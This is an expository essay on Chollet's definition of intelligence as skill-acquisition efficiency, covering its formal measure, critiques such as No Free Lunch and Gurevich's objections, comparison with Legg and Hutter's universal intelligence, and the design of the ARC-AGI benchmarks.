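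Image models trained on the web raise the same doubt. Researchers used to test image models on types of distortion missing from their training data. Recent models do very well on those tests, perhaps because web collections contain the same distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six new types of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. The new pictures were hard for current models, but the best models still matched or beat the best human observers, so good performance on the older tests was probably not all due to exposure to those distortions.

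Another approach is to control all of a model's training data instead of using text from the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a collection of simple stories, written by GPT-4, that should contain no spelling mistakes. Researchers can train a model from scratch on these stories alone, then test it on misspelt words, knowing that essentially none appeared in its training data. The drawback is that the model is small, so the results may not hold for a large one.

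When nobody can list everything a system has encountered, it is more useful to ask how similar a test task is to anything it might have encountered. Sculley and colleagues propose that no test item should be too similar to any training example, but they leave open how to measure similarity. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical measure for games. The designers checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions take 100 lines each, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer means the games are probably too alike. This works for games the designers have, but they can't run the check against everything in a model's training data.

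### Testing for what nobody foresaw

Testing for unknown unknowns can seem contradictory, because whoever writes the test has foreseen its tasks. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) contains a formal version of this objection. Any theory that generates novelty from defined worlds and a list of possible changes must be incomplete, because everything it can generate forms a closed world.

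The objection fails because Chollet requires a task to be new only to the system and its developer, not to everybody. Exam questions can be new to students even though their teacher knows them. Similarly, whoever writes a test of developer-aware generalisation can know the tasks, provided that person is independent of the developer and does not share the tasks with them.

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, has run evaluations on this principle in its SAIL-ON programme. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the version that uses Monopoly. Outside teams build programs that play the game, and the evaluators secretly change the game partway through a series. In a series of 40 games, for instance, the change might come at game 10 and stay until the end. The team does not know when the change will come,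 and its program must adapt as it plays, without stopping to retrain. The evaluators compare how often the program wins before and after the change.

Even small changes can matter. In ordinary Monopoly, a player must own both Boardwalk and Park Place, the two dark blue properties, before building on either. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build on it at once, and a player who understands the game will take advantage of this. But if both properties turn lime green, the old strategy works as well as before.

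*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives an independent evaluator's results for one team's Monopoly program. It played against three simple programs, so it would win 25% of its games if it were only as good as they were. Under normal rules it won about 76%, and the best rival team's program won 64%. Under the hardest changes of one type, apparently new kinds of object, its win rate fell to 29%, while the best rival won 43%. The stronger program under normal rules therefore coped worse with this type of change, as one would expect if skill and the ability to adapt are different things. But it won 82% of its games under the hardest changes of another type, so a change can be new to everyone who built a program without making the game harder for that program.

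The Monopoly teams knew that some change was coming and that the game would still be a form of Monopoly, and the evaluators published examples of possible changes. Kejriwal and Thomas say that such evaluations always need some good faith, since a team could try to detect a change from technical clues in the software. The teams knew the general type of task but not the specific tasks, as developers do for any test with a published format. Known and unknown unknowns differ by degree, according to how much the developer could guess.

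*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (Xu and Ren, 2022) proposes generating an artificial world in which most experience of the real one is useless, so that developers have less basis for guessing what the test will contain. Developers could not inspect this world or solve its problems before the test, but they could check all the data afterwards, so they would not have to take the result on trust. The paper offers a conceptual design and leaves building the world to future work.

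### What unseen tasks can and cannot show

Even when a developer has not seen the tasks in a test, a score on them supports conclusions only about similar tasks. For a hidden set of puzzles, those are most naturally other puzzles that the same people would write under the same rules. A single in-house studio made the ARC-AGI-3 games. It excluded language, numerals and cultural symbols, and it aimed for games that a person could finish in about twenty minutes. A system that does well on 55 hidden games will probably do well on a 56th from the same studio. It is much less certain that the system could cope with a flooded kitchen or a customer who changes their mind, and that claim would need separate evidence.

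*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the earlier ARC puzzles. The solver must find the simplest rule that turns one grid into another, and each puzzle has a single correct answer. Many real problems have several acceptable answers or none. A system could therefore become good at problems with this structure, including puzzles its developers had never seen, without becoming good at problems in general.

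Publishing a test also makes it less novel, because developers can study the tasks and the tasks can enter training data by accident. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from Google's Gemini 3. ARC's puzzles represent colours as numbers. The testers did not mention ARC in their instructions or explain which colour each number meant, but in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material, though not necessarily the puzzles in the test.

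The public ARC-AGI-3 games have the same problem. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games with models released after the games. The researchers removed the test's name and the games' identifiers, but they accept that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. They conclude only that the public set is close to exhausted.

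Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Under this strict rule, a test can't both stay new and be open to everyone, but Chollet valued benchmarks partly because anyone could rerun the same fixed test. Sculley and colleagues would give up the fixed test and repeat the procedure with new tasks each time. Secret test sets are a compromise, since the organisers can rerun them but outsiders have to trust the organisers.

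### Why no system can generalise to every problem

The No Free Lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results, show that no system could do better than chance on a test that gave every possible problem equal weight. So even if a larger and more varied sample supports a wider conclusion, such a test would not be the best one.

Suppose a learner has to label five objects as 0 or 1 and has seen the correct labels of three. The other two labels can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If these are equally likely, a learner that guesses 00 gets two, one, one or zero labels right, an average of one. Every other guess also averages one, whatever reasoning produced it, because the three known labels contain no information about the other two.

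Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states that all learning and search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest. In practice, a method's performance depends on how well its assumptions fit the problems that come up.

The result even applies to how researchers choose between methods. They normally hold back some data, see which method predicts it best and use that one. Wolpert shows that choosing the method that did worst would work equally well on average over all problems. He argues that trust in held-out data, and in contests with hidden test sets, depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has stated precisely.

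The theorems are weaker than they sound, because real problems are not an even mixture of all possible ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that giving every problem equal weight amounts to assuming that training data are no evidence about anything else. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the result holds for a set of equally likely search problems only if shuffling which answer belongs to which input always produces another problem in the set. A search for the lowest point in a landscape fails this condition, since neighbouring points usually have similar heights and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern. They show that sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

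*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) goes further and argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, which suits neural networks. One method could then do well on a very wide range of these problems. Wolpert would reply, correctly, that knowing the world is not uniform does not by itself show which method to prefer, but evidence about how methods perform on real problems can help us choose. The theorems rule out generalisation to every possible problem, but they leave open how general a system could be in the actual universe.

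### The choice of a human scope

Chollet separates "any task at all" from "universality", the ability to handle any task that a system could practically tackle in our universe. He accepts that the No Free Lunch theorem does not rule out universality, but he rejects it as a goal for other reasons. He proposes to measure AI on the range of tasks that people can learn.

One reason is that human intelligence, the usual model for general intelligence, is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, which is much like finding their way around. They are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, do much worse in three and effectively cannot solve them in four. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which can climb mountains and play basketball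 although it evolved for neither, but would not survive on most planets. On this view, the brain contains no universal intelligence for AI researchers to copy, and "general" always means general within some scope.

His other reason is practical. To measure intelligence, researchers have to decide which tasks count and how much weight to give each, and there is no neutral standard for doing so. He thinks human tasks are the only ones researchers can currently assess meaningfully. These tasks also allow comparison with people, who can take the same test.

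Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, by contrast, defined intelligence over all environments that a computer could simulate, with a single scale for every possible agent. No Free Lunch does not rule out their approach, because it need not weight every environment equally, but they acknowledged that they would have to solve several practical problems to make it a usable test. Chollet uses a narrower scope so that researchers can measure intelligence in practice.

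Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Chollet that people are specialised but object to his calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction in terms. Their more important complaint is that a human scope leaves out useful tasks that people cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is regarded as perhaps the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They would rather aim for systems that quickly learn to surpass people at anything important people do, and that can also do valuable things people can't.

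Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have defended human generality against this kind of argument by saying that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Their reply seems right for a measure of efficiency such as Chollet's, which is about what a learner achieves with limited resources.

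The charge of contradiction is mostly about the word "general", and Chollet can reply that he defined it. The complaint about missing tasks is more serious. His framework allows for systems with a wider scope than people have, and he expects that such systems may be possible, but a test limited to human tasks can't detect an ability to learn tasks that no person could learn. ARC-AGI-3 has this limit because its designers accepted a game only if at least two of ten people could finish it. The rule does ensure that a failing system has failed at something people can do.

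## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill: the formal measure

In Chollet's full definition, a system's intelligence is its efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the information relevant to a task that the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing once the best solution to the training cases is known. Chollet measures all three in bits, using algorithmic information theory.

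### The length of the shortest program

The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string. Chollet writes it H(s). *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the string.

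Conditional complexity, H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s₁ when given s₂ as input. Suppose one file holds a novel and another holds the same novel in capital letters. Each file has high complexity on its own, but the complexity of the second given the first is tiny, since the program only needs to capitalise letters. The information an input contains about the output is the amount by which it shortens the program.

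These lengths depend on the programming language. A translator lets one language run programs written in another, so switching languages changes any complexity by at most roughly the length of the translator. Mathematicians can often ignore this constant for very long strings.

### How a system produces a skill

Chollet's formal model separates the learner from what it learns to do. A task presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback. An intelligent system responds only through a skill program that it writes, which takes a situation as input and returns a response. During training, the system uses the feedback to update itself and write better skill programs. During evaluation, a finished skill program responds to new situations without further help from the system. The curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training.

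For OpenAI Five, the training procedure would be the intelligent system, the finished Dota 2 network would be the skill program, and the 45,000 years of play would be the curriculum. These terms formalise Chollet's distinction between process and product.

The division is less obvious for a system that adapts during a test. Jack Cole's entry in the early ARC contests trained a separate copy of its model for each puzzle. Each puzzle is most naturally read as a small task, with the worked examples as its curriculum and the retrained copy as its skill program.

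### Generalisation difficulty

Two programs are needed for the next formula. Sol is the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill, θ, in the evaluation. TrainSol is the shortest skill program that does as well as possible on the training situations. The generalisation difficulty of a task, for a given curriculum, is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

The numerator is the number of bits still needed to write the solution given the shortest optimal solution to the training cases. The denominator is the number needed to write it from scratch. GD is close to 0 if the training solution also works in the evaluation, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

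Chollet describes generalisation difficulty as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution "explained", but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. He must have meant the formula, because otherwise the easiest tasks, in which training already provides the whole answer, would have the highest difficulty.

The final measure uses a developer-aware version, which adds the system's initial state, IS₀, to what is already known:

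GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

If a developer builds the answer to a task into a system, the system's initial state, IS₀, already contains it, so the task has almost no generalisation difficulty for that system.

### Why the shortest program that fits may fail

The best short answer to the training cases can be a bad answer to later ones. Chollet illustrates this with three labelled points on a line. Suppose the point at −0.8 is labelled "no", and the points at 0.2 and 0.9 are labelled "yes". A very short program that fits all three is "answer yes if x is greater than 0". But the points show only that the boundary lies somewhere between −0.8 and 0.2. The program puts it at 0 because 0 is short to write, and nothing in the data favours that position. If the true boundary is at −0.5, the program will be wrong about every point between −0.5 and 0.

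A longer program could store the three points and give each new point the label of its nearest neighbour. It would put the boundary at −0.3 and make fewer mistakes on later cases. The extra length doesn't improve its results on the training cases, which the short program already gets right. Chollet concludes that a system that only finds the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with zero generalisation difficulty.

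A blogger's *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* suggests that the shortest program may not be the best description because, with three examples, a program that "cheats" by writing in some of the outputs may be shorter than one that contains the real rule.

The case for choosing the shortest program is much stronger when there are many examples. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data. This can work because there are few short rules. At most 2ᵏ rules can be described in k bits or fewer, so there are at most about a million rules of up to 20 bits. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of all cases has a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, of fitting 200 random examples. Even with a million such rules, the chance that any of them fits is below one in a thousand. With three examples,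 each such rule has a 73% chance of fitting, so a good fit is very weak evidence that a rule is right.

This calculation assumes that later cases come from the same source as the training cases. Chollet is mainly concerned with tasks where they don't, and in those tasks the number of examples offers no such protection.

### Priors and experience

Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already contains:

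P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch and 800 bits with the initial system as input, the system's priors for the task are 0.2. The formula counts information that a short program could extract from the system, even if the system itself cannot use it.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives, added up over every step t of training:

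E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

At each step, the first term is how much of the solution is missing given the system's current state, and the second is how much is missing once the new data are included. Irrelevant data and examples the system has already absorbed add nothing, but an example it failed to absorb counts again the next time. A slow learner's experience can therefore add up to many times the length of the solution. This formalises the complaint about OpenAI Five's 45,000 years. Five would do badly to the extent that it needed the same lessons repeatedly, and the number of years would not matter in itself.

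### The full measure and a worked example

Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the required skill and ω is the value the evaluator places on that skill. ω also makes tasks with different scoring scales comparable. The sum runs over the curricula C that bring the system to the required skill, each weighted by its probability. A system that succeeds with only half of the possible curricula loses the contribution of the other half. The final fraction divides the difficulty of the generalisation by all the information the system had about the task. Another version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

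In an example with one task and one curriculum, the task has a 1,000-bit solution and ω × θ is 1. Two systems learn the task to the required skill.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 (400 bits) | 0.05 (50 bits) |
| Priors | 0.2 (200 bits) | 0.9 (900 bits) |
| Experience | 0.5 (500 bits) | 0.08 (80 bits) |
| Score | 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.05 / 0.98 ≈ 0.05 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the systems equal, since they have the same skill. On Chollet's measure, A scores about eleven times as high as B, because B started with most of the answer, while A had to go well beyond what its initial state and the training cases provided.

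A's priors and experience cover only 700 of the 1,000 bits. The other 300 may be missing because the formula counts only information about the shortest program, and A may have reached the required skill with a different one. A deterministic system that does find the shortest program must get all 1,000 bits from its initial state and its data, so its priors and experience add up to about 1 or more.

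The example also shows that the length of the solution cancels out, so a long solution does not by itself raise the score. A's score is 400 bits divided by 700, and B's is 50 divided by 980. Even a very long solution can have no generalisation difficulty if the training cases already cover it.

### Comparison with universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter had used much the same mathematics twelve years earlier for a different measure. In their model, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. They call their measure universal intelligence and define it as

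Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.

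*Universal Intelligence* justifies this weighting by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. People count 10 as the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for it.

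Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. It earns high rewards at chess, but the measure gives chess a tiny weight because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter reason that it would score lower than a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue would also score low on Chollet's measure, because people built the game into it and left it little to learn.

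A machine with a hand-written program for each of a huge number of environments, and a way to recognise which one it is in, would have high universal intelligence, because that measure depends only on rewards. It would score low on Chollet's measure, because its priors would contain nearly all the answers. This difference is the formal version of Chollet's objection to benchmarks that simply add more known tasks. Learning fast can raise an agent's universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter point out, but the measure makes no deduction for what the agent knew at the start.

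Weighting by simplicity also makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). Chollet avoids this by averaging over a set of tasks, but someone has to choose the set.

### What the formula can be calculated for

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that no general method exists for computing the length of a shortest description. Finding a program that works gives only an upper bound on that length. Running every shorter program can't always rule out a better one, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

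*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), the most direct published criticism of Chollet's mathematics, adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true complexity. Upper limits on complexity help little here, because priors and experience are calculated from differences between complexities. In the worked example, System A's priors are (1,000 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.2. If researchers had found only a 1,500-bit solution but estimated the 800 bits correctly, they would get (1,500 − 800) / 1,500, or about 0.47.

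Legg and Hutter faced the same objection and answered it with a comparison to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it better to define a concept as cleanly as possible and accept that tests of it will be imperfect. The reply is good, and it suits Chollet particularly well because he objects to defining intelligence by tests that developers can prepare for.

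It protects the definition, though, and leaves open what the formula adds to the verbal definition. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, not as the one true definition of intelligence. Test designers can use it to decide what to control or report: which tasks are in scope, what prior knowledge a system had and how much training it received. Gurevich observes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism and thinks the theory can serve only as motivation and inspiration. That view is not very far from Chollet's own description of his aim.

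### The choice of programming language

Gurevich's other technical objection is harder to answer. Changing the programming language alters complexity by only a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A random string of N bits has a complexity of about N in most languages, but almost zero in a language with a special command for printing that string.

Generalisation difficulty is a ratio, so adding a large constant to both complexities can distort it. Gurevich supposes that H(Sol | TrainSol) is 1 bit and H(Sol) is 100 bits, which gives a difficulty of 0.01, near the bottom of the scale. In another language that adds a million bits to every complexity, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1, the top of the scale.

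In the example of Systems A and B, the same change shrinks A's lead from elevenfold to 40%. Priors and experience in bits stay the same, because the extra million cancels when one complexity is subtracted from another. The missing part of the solution does change, so A's score becomes 1,000,400 / 700, or about 1,429, against about 1,020 for B. If A had needed 800 bits of experience instead of 500, it would still have beaten B in the original language, by 0.40 to 0.05, but it would lose in the new language, by about 1,000 to 1,020.

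The obvious remedy is to fix one simple language with little built into it, which Gurevich accepts would work in principle. A language that adds a million bits to everything is plainly perverse, but the argument does show that a score has no meaning until someone names the language. It also shows that reasonable languages could disagree when solutions are short, as they may be for ARC puzzles.

Universal intelligence has the same weakness in a more severe form. Legg and Hutter admitted that their rankings could depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that fixes the length of every program, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can overturn the rankings. For any policy a computer can follow, however stupid, they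 construct a machine that gives enormous weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the agent first departs from it. On a suitable machine of this kind, the stupid policy scores close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

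Bennett's survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same charge against Chollet. It describes his formalism as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's and calls both "highly subjective", because they treat intelligence as a property of software that interacts with the world only through an interpreter. The two formalisms are related, but the result for universal intelligence does not carry over directly to Chollet's, because Leike and Hutter's construction shifts weight between environments, whereas Chollet's evaluator sets the task weights by hand. Gurevich's ratio argument applies to Chollet's formalism instead.

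### Task values and prior knowledge

Setting the weights by hand also has a drawback, because the choice can decide which system counts as more intelligent, and no measurement of either system can settle which weighting is right. Suppose System X scores 0.6 on board games and 0.2 on household jobs, while System Y scores 0.3 and 0.4. If both weights are 1, X is more intelligent, with an average of 0.40 to Y's 0.35. If the weight on household jobs is raised to 3, Y is more intelligent, with 0.75 to X's 0.60.

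Chollet openly accepts that a score depends on the evaluator's choice of scope and values, so the evaluator has to state both. That seems better than hiding the choice in a reference machine, but two laboratories that choose differently could both apply the formula correctly and still disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that tests built on the definition may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

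Priors are hard to measure in practice. For a program as simple as ANALOGY, one can read the code and see what its author supplied. But a language model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and nobody can say how many bits of a given solution they contain. It is also unclear when learning begins. Everything the model took from the web counts as priors if learning is measured from the end of pretraining, but as experience if it is measured from the beginning. The sum of priors and experience may be similar either way, but generalisation difficulty depends on the initial state and the training cases, both of which change with the starting point.

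The formula can also penalise knowledge in ways that seem wrong. A physicist would score much lower than a beginner who learned to solve the same new mechanics problem equally well, because the physicist started closer to the answer. Chollet would say that the physicist's high skill is different from the beginner's efficient learning, and that a comparison of their intelligence should use a task for which both start with similar knowledge. In practice, the measure works best when priors are few and roughly equal, and evaluators can hold them constant without counting them.

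### The missing cost of computation

The formula does not include time, energy or computing power. A system that finds a rule quickly and one that finds it by trying a billion candidates get the same score if they had the same priors and experience. Vahdati and colleagues report that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000 once cost is included. They present this as support for Chollet's framework, but it supports the general idea of measuring efficiency rather than his formula, which counts only information and would not reflect the difference.

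Leaving out running time also distorts the idea of a shortest solution if the definition is taken literally. The shortest program for perfect chess probably consists of the rules and an instruction to try every possible game to the end. Shannon's estimate implies that this program could never finish, but the definition does not require it to. Under the definition, Deep Blue's thousands of hand-tuned features therefore contain almost no information about the solution beyond the rules. The features were valuable because they made good play possible in the time available. Versions of algorithmic complexity that include running time would address this, but they require another choice about how many bits to add for each second.

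Chollet acknowledges that efficiency could also be measured in computation, time, energy or risk, but he focuses on information. Legg and Hutter defend leaving computing resources out of the definition of intelligence. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity, though an important engineering goal. The rat example is persuasive about the word "intelligence" but less so about Chollet's measure. His definition already includes efficiency, so he needs a reason to count one resource and leave out the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* instead combines data, time, computation and risk into a single count of actions, though it doesn't count the model's internal reasoning.

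### Rival definitions and later refinements

Some critics doubt that intelligence means efficient learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical language model that reliably gives correct answers to one kind of problem, and whose parameters are then fixed so it can no longer learn. By that paper's definition, the frozen model is still intelligent within its domain, and Chollet's measure assesses a distinct dimension of intelligence. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but also doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. He put the question to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who asked in reply what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

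An answer to Valiant might begin with fluid intelligence in people, which psychologists can measure and which Chollet had in mind. The correspondence for machines has to be established by experiment, because the formula cannot establish it. The dispute over the word "intelligence" matters less, since an evaluator who prefers to call the frozen model intelligent can still want to know how efficiently a system learns.

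Bennett (2024) challenges the mathematics more fundamentally in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, denying that rules generalise because their descriptions are short. A rule's length depends on the language used to write it, while its success depends on what it permits and forbids. Bennett argues that a learner should choose the weakest hypothesis, meaning the least specific one that fits the data. In practice weak rules often have short descriptions, which on this account is why simplicity has seemed to work. If Bennett is right, Chollet's use of program length to express how much of a solution is missing is at best a convenient proxy.

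Other researchers have kept the idea of generalisation difficulty without trying to measure it for every task. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds a family of small artificial worlds from combinations of rules. The experimenters hold some rules out of training, and the difficulty of a test depends on how many they hold out and which ones, which anyone can compute. The paper places its three easier levels within Chollet's local generalisation and describes the hardest as a small step towards broad generalisation. The program-length check that the ARC-AGI-3 designers ran on pairs of games is a similar compromise. It can be computed because it uses programs that people have written instead of the shortest possible ones, but it can miss a resemblance that nobody has noticed.

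## How the ARC-AGI tests are built and scored

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, so he turned its ideas into practical requirements for test designers. He asks for tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. The test should limit practice, so that developers can't raise scores by generating more training data. Its designers should list all the prior knowledge the tasks assume, and assume only knowledge that people have, which makes the test fair to both humans and machines. The test should be reliable, meaning that different researchers testing the same system get the same result. It should also be valid, which Chollet would establish by checking whether success on the test correlates with success on a range of real tasks.

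| Requirement | Design choice in ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Unknown tasks | Each puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles stay secret |
| Limited practice | Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, and people wrote most puzzles by hand |
| Stated priors | Chollet published a list based on Core Knowledge |
| Fairness to humans and machines | The puzzles use no language or pictures of real objects, and people need no training |
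| Reliability | The puzzles are fixed and each has one exact answer |
| Validity | None in 2019; Chollet left this to later studies |

### The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, or occasionally two or three. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with ten possible colours. The solver chooses the answer's height, its width and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts at each new grid. A system's score is the share of puzzles it solves.

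In one of Chollet's puzzles, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. In a simplified version, the first example might contain three L-shapes, two crosses and a square, and its output might be a small grid holding one L-shape. Several rules would fit, such as "copy the L-shape", "copy the shape nearest the top left corner" or "copy the most common shape". The second example contains four crosses, two squares and an L-shape, with a square nearest the corner, and its output is a cross. Only "copy the most common shape" fits both examples. If the test grid holds five squares, two L-shapes and a cross, the solver should draw one square in a grid just large enough to hold it.

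To solve this puzzle, a person has to see touching cells as one object, recognise the same shape in different places, and count. Chollet based his list of such abilities on Core Knowledge, a theory of the basic assumptions people are born with, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. The list includes the assumptions that objects hold together, persist when partly hidden, and affect each other by contact. It also covers goals, counting and simple arithmetic with numbers up to about ten, and elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation and being inside or outside a boundary.

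ARC Prize gives two reasons for limiting the tests to this kind of knowledge. Puzzles in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems that had not trained on much text. And if a system had special knowledge of a task that people lacked, its score would partly measure how cleverly its developers had supplied that knowledge.

Chollet published 400 training puzzles and 400 evaluation puzzles, and kept another 200 private. Developers could use the training puzzles to try out their systems and to teach a program the Core Knowledge ideas. They could also read the public evaluation puzzles and write a solution to each, so Chollet needed the private set to enforce the rule that nobody had seen the tasks. He also avoided generating most of the puzzles with a program. A program written by a person would probably be fairly simple, and a developer who worked out how it operated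 could solve every puzzle it produced.

### Weaknesses, and what ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet listed several weaknesses when he released the test. He had not measured how much generalisation any puzzle required, though he hoped to estimate it from how well people did. He had no evidence that the test was valid. Because there were only 1,000 puzzles and some might share ideas, a shortcut might solve many of them without intelligence, and he planned public competitions to find out whether one existed. He also said that the nature of innate human knowledge was an open question, so his list of that knowledge might be wrong.

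His remaining complaint was that answers were marked only right or wrong, and the solver had little chance to try out an idea and learn from the result. He suggested letting solvers ask for new test grids and get feedback on their answers until they were reliably right. The score would be the amount of feedback they needed, a measure closer to his definition of intelligence than a count of correct answers.

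Competitors did find a shortcut in brute-force search. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries to the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of combinations of grid operations until one reproduced the examples. The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in all four competitions from 2020 to 2024, and had given out about 10,000 scores on them. Each score could reveal a little about the puzzles. For example, if a team added one operation to its program and its score rose by a point, it learned that the operation was useful for a hidden puzzle.

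ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids, but its rules are harder to find by trying combinations. Its puzzles usually have larger grids, more objects and several rules that interact. In one, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the last, so the solver can't tell where the fourth object goes without placing the first three. Some puzzles define a symbol's meaning within the grid, or apply a rule differently depending on what surrounds an object.

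The designers also tested people more thoroughly for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-1, they had only two people's scores on the private puzzles, 97% and 98%, and some outside studies. For ARC-AGI-2, 407 people took part in 90-minute in-person sessions, earning $115 to $150 plus $5 for each correct puzzle. The designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. They then divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. A score on one set should therefore be a fair guide to a score on another, at least for people.

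Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's results and their occupation, technical experience or self-rated skill at puzzles. They take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem solving rather than specialised knowledge. The finding is some evidence for that, although self-ratings may be too inaccurate to reveal a modest relationship.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

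ARC-AGI-3 uses games because people outside tests usually have to find information for themselves, whereas a static puzzle gives the solver all of it at the start. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the benchmark is meant to cover: exploring, building a model of how the game works, deciding what the goal is, and planning how to reach it. Researchers had tested AI on Atari games for years, but the designers complained in their preview of *ARC-AGI-3* that those tests ignored efficiency, let developers build in their own knowledge, and had no truly hidden test set.

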